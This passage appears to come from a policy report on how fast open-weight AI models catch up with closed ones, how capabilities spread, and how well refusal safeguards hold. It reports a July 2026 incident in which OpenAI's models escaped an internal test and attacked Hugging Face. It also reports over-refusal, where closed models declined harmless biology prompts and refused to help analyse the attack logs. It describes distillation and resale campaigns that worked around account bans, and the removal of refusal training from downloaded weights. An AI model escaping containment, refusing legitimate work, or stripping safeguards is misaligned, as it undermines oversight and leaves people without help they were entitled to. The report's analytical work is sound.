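| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter definition |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
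| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | One cyber capability | About 5 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

### Public tests and private tests

DeepSeek's own report on V4 Pro made the model look about as capable as closed models that were two months old. CAISI put the lag at eight months. Almost all of the six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included two tests whose questions are not public.

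Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model for the kinds of questions they know it will face. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models probably do more of this tuning, so it warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. People who want to misuse a model are unlikely to ask it questions from a public test, so the longer lags on private tests are probably closer to what they would experience.

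Private testing can underestimate open-weight models, because an outside tester may not know how to get the best from an unfamiliar model. AISI says its results probably understate what open-weight models can do, slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a form of instruction that Z.ai recommends. Correcting for an effect of that size could shorten an estimated lag of eight months by a month or so, but would not reduce it to two months.

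### What counts as catching up

Two analysts using the same scores can get different lags. In Epoch AI's table for May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April, scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. An analyst who considers GPT-5 matched and counts from its release gets a lag of more than eight months. An analyst who counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, because the closed frontier was clearly ahead by then, gets five months.

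Scores also have margins of error, and Kimi K2.6 is less than two points behind Gemini 3 Pro. To account for this, Epoch AI randomly resamples its data many times and recalculates every score. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. This rule is generous, and when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six, the same as in CAISI's July comparison. The choice of rule could explain most of the apparent disagreement between the two organisations.

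The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. An average over a whole period, like Epoch AI's, is therefore longer than a lag measured only on release days. If a new leading open-weight model came out every two months, the difference would be about a month.

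The lag measured on an open-weight model's release day is the shortest wait for any fixed capability that the model newly makes available. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days at the highest level it reached. Its release also made available every level between the previous best open-weight model and that one. Closed models had reached most of those lower levels earlier, so people without access to closed models had waited longer for them.

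A model's average score can also be low even if it has occasionally succeeded. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, well behind the 28.5 of the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the most reliable closed models. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but if the true rate were 10%, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In computing, trying again is easy. A failed attempt at laboratory work uses up materials and time and gives others another chance to notice, so in biology the lag in reliability probably matters more than the lag in first success.

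### Models that companies keep back

All of these estimates measure the lag from the date when outsiders can test a closed model or when its developer announces it, but the developer had the capability earlier. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so measuring from the announcement makes the lag about four months longer. If a company never mentions a model, outsiders have no date to measure from.

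A second reason Epoch AI gives for why its figure may be too short is that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka gives the same caution. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, so a rule that counts only publicly available models would leave it out, even though Anthropic had publicly described what it could do.

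In a threat assessment, it is useful to measure the lag both from when the developer first had the capability and from when it was disclosed. The first measure describes how the technology spreads. The adaptation buffer, meaning the time available to prepare before the capability is widely available, in practice starts when the capability is disclosed.

### Whether past lags predict the next one

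Every figure in the table measures the lag between today's open-weight models and the closed models they have matched. Planners usually want to know how long the newest closed capability will take to spread. Past lags are only a guide to that, because capabilities that no open-weight model has matched yet have no lag to measure. A capability that was unusually hard to copy would not appear in the averages until somebody had copied it.

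AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Evidence from Fasano and colleagues suggests that an open-weight model had repeated at least part of the jump by September. The same question now arises about a newer jump. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend and up from the best closed model's score of 159 in the spring.

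Forecasting the lag by extending a trend line has worked badly so far. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the shrinking lag on one index until it reached zero. An average over 18 tests at the time gave a lag of just under five months. On the predicted date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure.

The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete has doubled every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to three months but open-weight models still reached each capability 4.4 months after closed ones, the ratio would rise to almost 2.8.

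### From the data centre to the home computer

Few people could run the open-weight models in these comparisons at home. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Versions that fit on ordinary hardware arrive some time after a model can first be downloaded, which adds to the lag behind the frontier.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the performance of frontier models by a year or less. That lag is shorter than Toner's estimate of a couple of years between a world-class computing cluster and a laptop. Epoch AI had listed no newer version of the finding as of the end of October 2026.

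A rough check using its scores for May 2026 is consistent with the 2025 finding. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9. It is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion weights, which a high-end gaming card can hold after compression. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 by April 2025, ten months earlier. The comparison assumes that compression and the move to home hardware reduce performance only a little, and the margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151.

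The value to an assessor of the additional wait for a version that runs at home depends on the cost of running a large model in the meantime, which is very low. AISI estimated that a long cyber exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. Few people could not afford those rates, so a home version would mainly let users do without a cloud provider.

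### What is known about biology

None of the estimates above measures a lag in biological capability. The best source for estimating one is a public dashboard from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security. It has scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, on more than a dozen measures, all run in the same way. It also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. When SecureBio launched the dashboard, it concluded that frontier models had passed its human-expert baselines and that scores were still rising, but it did not give a lag for open-weight models. A researcher could estimate one by taking the date when a closed model reached a given level of the index and finding when an open-weight model first reached it.

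SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which concerns how often models refuse dangerous questions, says closed models are only "around 4 months" ahead of open-weight models. This matches Epoch AI's general estimate from May 2026 and may well come from it, so it should not count as separate evidence about biology.

The lag is harder to measure in biology than in mathematics because closed models often refuse to answer biology questions. Before GPT-5.5 was released, SecureBio compared a version of it with older models, including Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of one set of questions, yet it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes Opus 4 look incapable, and an open-weight model that answers everything could appear to be ahead of it. But if refusals are left out, the score depends on less than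 a tenth of the questions, which may be the easier ones. CAISI reduces this problem in its general tests by running closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

Government testers have published little on biological capability in open-weight models. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI asked the model sensitive biological questions and checked whether it would answer and in how much detail, but did not grade the answers for accuracy.

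Assessors therefore have only general figures, and there are arguments for using them. Much of what makes a model good at software, such as careful reasoning and broad knowledge, also helps it with biology. Estimates of the lag in different fields are also fairly similar, mostly between four and eight months. However, AISI explicitly warns against drawing inferences from its cyber results to other capabilities, and a developer can affect a model's ability in one field alone, for example by removing certain material from the training data.

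CAISI's tests in physics, chemistry and biology suggest that a general lag could overstate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in scientific knowledge and advice. On one test, which includes doctoral-level research problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, GPT-5.5 79% and Opus 4.6 72%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had an overall lag of eight months, but on science questions it had roughly caught up with Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old. Some of this closeness comes from high scores bunching together near the top of easier tests, and the differences are not much larger than the margins of error. For long pieces of work that a model carries out by itself, the cyber results suggest a longer wait.

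An assessor can use a general capability index to estimate when open-weight models matched the o3 virology result that Bengio and colleagues cite. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147.3, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. An assessor could reasonably infer that a downloadable model about as good as o3 at virology troubleshooting arrived around that time, give or take several months. Confirming this would require comparing the two models on the virology test itself. Closed models have since improved, and the version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested outperformed every expert who took that test.

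Most specialised biological models are already open-weight, and there is often no leading closed model to compare them with. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological risks, expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models, according to its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Biologists still collect most large datasets for ordinary scientific purposes, with little thought for training AI, and a company that can pay for better data need not share it. If NTI is right, open biological models will begin to trail proprietary ones, which has hardly happened so far.

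## Case records of how models reach new users

The measured lags show how long open-weight developers took to match a closed model, but not how the capability got from one developer to the next. The evidence on that comes from individual cases. The route matters to an assessor because it affects whether a developer, or anyone else, can later cut off the new users.

### Open release

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3 that summer. No other route gives a capability to so many people as quickly as publishing weights does. Anyone could copy these files the day they went online.

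Hosting companies run these models for anyone who pays. One of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. According to SemiAnalysis, that is twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. If a host turns a customer away, the customer can try another host that has the same model file.

GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a release that its developer cannot take back. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

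In 2025, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight model R1 in May that year, and Özcan and colleagues note that by July it scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of capability tests. Those tests differed from the ones Anthropic used to judge weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. No common standard required DeepSeek to assess that risk before releasing the update.

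### Paid access and resale

A closed model can also reach the public within a day, because customers need only an account. This should be the easiest route to reverse, since the developer can close the account later, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several cases in which it was harder than that.

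Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but resellers open accounts under false identities and sell the access. One account that Anthropic investigated was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it to run Claude for about three weeks.

Some people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as output from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. This can distort measurements of lags, because a tester who uses a developer's own service may be scoring another company's model. Testing the downloaded weights avoids the problem.

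When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company can now demand proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling access or working from a barred country. A ban still helps because the user loses time and money and can no longer use that account.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Most developers do this with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. The term originally meant a more exact method. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't use that method on a closed model, because the model's developer doesn't show customers the necessary information. Rivals can only do something closer to learning from a very large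 set of worked examples.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed count for Claude. In it, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

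| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which ran a resale service through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect transcripts.

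The Alibaba total is much larger than the one Anthropic gave earlier in the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The later total covers an overlapping period but is higher by more than 122 million. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 122 million would take over 40 days, longer than the time between Constantin's article on 24 June and the end of July. Either the June count stopped some time before the article, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The rise from 29 million to 151 million is therefore a poor guide to how fast distillation grew.

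Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected, so many of these exchanges were not training material. Anthropic lists Qwen 3.5 among the models that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers, but Alibaba had released Qwen 3.5 models by February. The exchanges counted from May onwards therefore cannot have shaped those models, though earlier traffic may have.

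The developer that collects the answers and trains on them gains the capability first, after weeks or months. If it publishes the weights, everyone else gains it too. Anthropic can ban the accounts used to collect the answers, but it cannot recover the transcripts.

The report's most important claim for biology is that distillation can pass dangerous biological or cyber capabilities to a student model even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic says its own experiments show this. The student model does not inherit the safeguards. If this is right, a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions protects against people who ask them but does not stop a rival from copying much of the underlying ability. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

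Safeguards made one targeted campaign harder. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker.

### What the accused companies have said

The companies named have said little in public. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that none of the four immediately answered a request for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*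 that Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the June accusation either.

China's foreign ministry responded by telling the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Neither ministry addressed the account and exchange counts.

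In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Two weeks is far too short to collect the data and train a leading model, so the reply is convincing about Fable 5. It does not address Anthropic's later evidence about Moonshot's use of Opus models. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

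### How far distillation explains catching up

If distillation were the main reason open-weight models keep up, stopping it would give defenders much more time. American officials tend to argue this way. CyberScoop reports that the three agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is critical to China's industrial policy for AI. In April, Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

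Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate from published results how much companies gain from distillation, which can't be measured by the effort they put into it. On a graduate-level science test, smaller Qwen models trained on R1's answers matched models that had needed several times more computing. On a mathematics test, the saving was at least a hundredfold. Because the savings differ so much between the two tests, they are of little use for predicting general ability. A research model called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it must account for only part of the saving.

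Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That would narrow a tenfold computing disadvantage but not close it. A shortage of data is unlikely to limit distillation, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

People who build open models mostly think distillation has a smaller effect than officials suppose. Developers usually train a model on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly supplies the worked examples, and that its share of the final performance is falling as developers do more reinforcement learning. Lambert also thinks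 Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and research teams sometimes get better results from a smaller one.

Beren (2026) takes a similar view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. Beren suspects that Chinese companies distill because it is much cheaper than paying experts, and points out that China has plenty of experts who could write the material instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data.

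Distillation probably shortens the lag, but it probably isn't the main reason the lag is short. A proper test would compare two leading models from the same developer, one trained with a rival model's answers and one without, but companies have little reason to publish that comparison. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a field where others are far ahead, because even a modest set of good answers gives it a start. So if a frontier company gained a large lead in some biological skill and sold access to it, rivals could copy that skill sooner than the general estimates suggest.

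### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would have everything that an open release provides, perhaps without the developer noticing. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft from a frontier developer. The best-known prosecution is of a former Google engineer who was indicted in 2024, as Axios notes. The charges concerned trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not a model itself. Those secrets would help a rival train models.

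*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public assessment of the risk that attackers will steal a model's weights. It catalogues 38 ways they might reach the weights and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

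An assessor should probably worry less about a state stealing a model's weights than about what happens to the weights afterwards. States need the model's help least, and one that had stolen a valuable model would have good reasons not to share it. A thief who posted the weights online would create the same situation as an open release, except that nobody would have tested the model with open release in mind.

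Leaks have already happened with less capable models. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta tried to get copies taken down, but people kept sharing them. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee at one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the weights got out through people with legitimate access, which is a reason to consider both how many organisations hold a copy and how well the developer guards its own.

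### Rebuilding from public knowledge

A developer can also work out for itself how a rival achieved something. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, in January 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new method, others reverse-engineer it, and the gap closes. Open-weight models took about 8.5 months to close the gap opened by o1, and less than five to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the next cycle.

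Epoch AI notes an earlier case from biology, in which a small team of academics nearly reproduced the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Specialised biological models need comparatively little computing, so people can rebuild one without working for a large company.

Knowing that something is possible lets other developers invest in it with less fear of failure. Once several groups understand a method, no one can withdraw it, but using it still takes time and computing. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a training run, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing for experiments than for final training.

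Case records rarely separate rebuilding from distillation. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, so even R1 may be an example of both.

### What slows the spread

Because renting computing power is cheap, the size of the largest models mainly slows people who want to run one privately. Developers have made smaller versions of R1 by distillation, but these lose some of its abilities. On the graduate-level science test in Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 71.5%, a version with 32 billion active parameters (weights in use at any one time) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Guessing would give about 25%. On the mathematics test, the smallest version still scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. Small models seem to keep reasoning skills better than knowledge, and biology needs a lot of knowledge. These models date from early 2025, and later ones of the same size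 are better, but Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's full range of abilities.

Export controls on chips limit the computing power available to train models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI expects the controls, together with China's slower chip production, to keep that gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and Chinese developers have still built and published strong models. The controls may still help biological security by delaying the release of a model capable enough to increase biological threats.

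Secrecy about methods has a similar effect but is harder to maintain, because researchers change jobs and others can study a public model's behaviour. Developers have become more careful about what they show. Claude, for example, now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. A company can also withhold the model itself. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and outsiders had no answers to copy during that time.

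Of the measures that slow the spread of models, limiting access to vetted users is the one most clearly designed with biology in mind. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, to selected organisations. In mid-2026 it began to sponsor access for developers of biodefence tools and extended access to some US government and allied partners. The first group included SecureBio, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, according to Turner (2026), in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. Turner thinks vetting makes sense for a tool whose same capability can be used for defence or attack, but regards the promised advantage for defenders as an undemonstrated goal.

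Vetting also makes distillation harder. All the distillation campaigns Anthropic described targeted its public models, and it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Anthropic now argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter cannot reliably tell a legitimate researcher from a malicious one. The protection lasts until a developer without such a programme publishes an equally capable model.

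### Why developers publish weights, and why some stop

Companies can benefit commercially from publishing a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues describe companies that give a capability away to encourage others to build on it and to raise demand for their other products. Publishing weights can also weaken competitors, because customers are less willing to pay high prices for a closed model when a free one is nearly as good. A successful release can lead other companies to publish weights too. After DeepSeek released R1, several Chinese companies began to do so, and Baidu, which had favoured closed models, cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening its own.

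Governments have their own reasons to support open models. France sees Mistral's as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. China gains influence as well as customers when developers around the world adopt its models. In 2025, however, Özcan and colleagues wondered whether Beijing might eventually restrict releases to protect its strategic interests. They thought the United States might encourage open release up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as security assets.

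Researchers benefit from open-weight models because they can examine and modify them directly, which is hard to do through someone else's service. By mid-2025 the hosting site Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models. Özcan and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of the economic value of open-weight models. They rely on studies of open-source software and open science, whose findings may not apply to these models.

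An incident at Hugging Face illustrates the security benefits of open-weight models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and attacked the site (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026). A public health laboratory investigating an outbreak could face similar refusals. Vetted access would help only if the laboratory already had approval.

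Companies sometimes change their minds about releasing model weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open models were the way forward, but according to Epoch AI, Meta later reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed and offer open versions "eventually". Withholding weights slows the spread of capable models only if the other leading developers do it too.

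### Why the known cases are not a fair sample

Nearly all the detailed cases of distillation and resale come from a company that monitored its own service and chose to publish its findings. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. A developer that looks less carefully or does not publish its findings adds nothing to the record. The counts also depend on how well a company can link accounts to an organisation, so a higher total may reflect better investigation.

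The sample is also skewed toward Chinese developers. Anthropic bars access from China, so a Chinese developer that uses Claude breaks the rules whatever it asks, and Anthropic has a reason to look for it. Zyphra, which is not Chinese, also trains on other models' answers, but nobody has published comparable counts for developers outside China. The main accounts come from interested parties, including American companies that compete with the firms they accuse and Chinese state media that defend those firms.

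Theft of model weights is probably the most under-reported way that models reach new users. A competent thief hides the theft, and a company that discovers one has commercial and security reasons not to disclose it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

Open-weight models reach the most people but have the thinnest case records, because their developers don't see users' requests. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since one download can serve thousands of users or none. An assessor who compared the number of reported cases would conclude that most misuse involves closed models, but misuse of closed models is reported more often because their developers can detect it.

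## Tests and surveys of safeguards in downloadable models

A capability can spread by any of these routes without its safeguards. It matters a good deal to an assessor whether the safeguards are still in place.

### How often models refuse

The most direct evidence comes from SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tested 52 models from ten developers with 542 prompts about biology. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds.

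The prompts fall into three classes. The 249 most dangerous cover a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the researchers think a model should refuse them whoever asks. Another 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists. The last 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. Some of these touch on risky subjects in a general way, to test whether a model can distinguish them from dangerous requests.

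Each model received every prompt ten times. Three smaller models then judged whether each reply contained the requested content. A reply that did counted as an answer, even if it was full of warnings. On the 398 prompts in the two risky classes, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The researchers tested four of the closed models again on 2 July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Risky prompts refused | Second test |
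|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% | |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | |

No open-weight model refused half of the risky prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% even though both came out in the spring of 2026, so age does not explain the low rates. Some closed models also had low refusal rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about a tenth of the prompts. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, because Anthropic reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models.

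In its first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly less often than gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Within weeks its refusal rate had risen by 28 points, which SecureBio attributes to new refusals by the service through which people reach the model. Google could make that change for every user at once, but OpenAI cannot change the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people already have. A filter that runs on a company's servers is also not included when people download a model's weights.

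A company can also loosen its safeguards. Between the first and second tests, the refusal rate fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20. An assessor who relies on a closed model's score therefore needs a recent one.

The most cautious models are less useful because they also refuse harmless prompts. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the prompts it wrongly refused were close to the boundary between safe and dangerous. Better filtering doesn't always lead to more wrongful refusals, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many harmless prompts after the change as before. When it does, legitimate researchers may turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when it needed help with its attack logs.

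### What strong safeguards on closed models achieve

SecureBio argues that even the most robust closed-model safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. Someone looking for help needs only one model that will give it, so protection depends on the least cautious model capable of the task. The least cautious of the 52 models consistently refused only 19 of the 398 risky prompts. Only ten prompts drew consistent refusals from every model.

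Marshall and colleagues say that a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if people can easily get a comparably capable model that refuses only 6% of the time. This argument depends on whether the permissive model is capable enough, and the model near 6% in their test was well behind the frontier. SecureBio's reply relies on its four-month lag, a general estimate that was not measured in biology.

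Even if the four-month figure is right, safeguards on closed models still protect the newest capabilities for that long, which helps if somebody uses the time to prepare. They also stop people who don't think to switch models, but they do much less to protect capabilities that people can already download. SecureBio's phrase seems about right for last year's capabilities and too pessimistic for this year's.

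Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a narrow definition of dangerous biological content and have all their models refuse to provide it. If every capable model refused, a would-be attacker would gain nothing by switching between them. They acknowledge that a common standard could also create common blind spots. Their test already found one shared blind spot, a theme on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. They withhold the theme's name for safety reasons.

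### What a refusal test leaves out

BioTIER does not check whether answers are correct. A confident but useless reply gets the same score as a good one, so a low refusal rate sets an upper limit on how much information a person could get but is weak evidence of how much the model would help them. SecureBio plans to grade the quality of answers in later versions.

A yes-or-no score also hides partial help. *RefusalBench*, another test of refusals in biology, found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged on dual-use prompts but helped anyway. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risk levels apart, although it ranked seventh in refusal rate. BioTIER counts partial help as an answer, so it doesn't miss these cases, but it scores a small hint the same as a full explanation.

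Marshall and colleagues did not test other languages, longer conversations or deliberate attempts to get past a refusal. Persistent users may therefore get more help from both open and closed models than the scores indicate.

A more basic limitation for downloadable models is that anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. The 47.1% refusal rate for gpt-oss-120b describes the model as OpenAI published it, which is still useful to know because many people will run it unchanged. But whether an open-weight model refuses 47% of risky prompts or 6% probably matters very little to a determined person.

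### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Instead of training a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, developers can try to keep it from learning that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with most of the dual-use biology removed.

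The filtered models did much worse on questions about the material removed from their training data, and in one format they did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, so a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has little financial reason not to filter.

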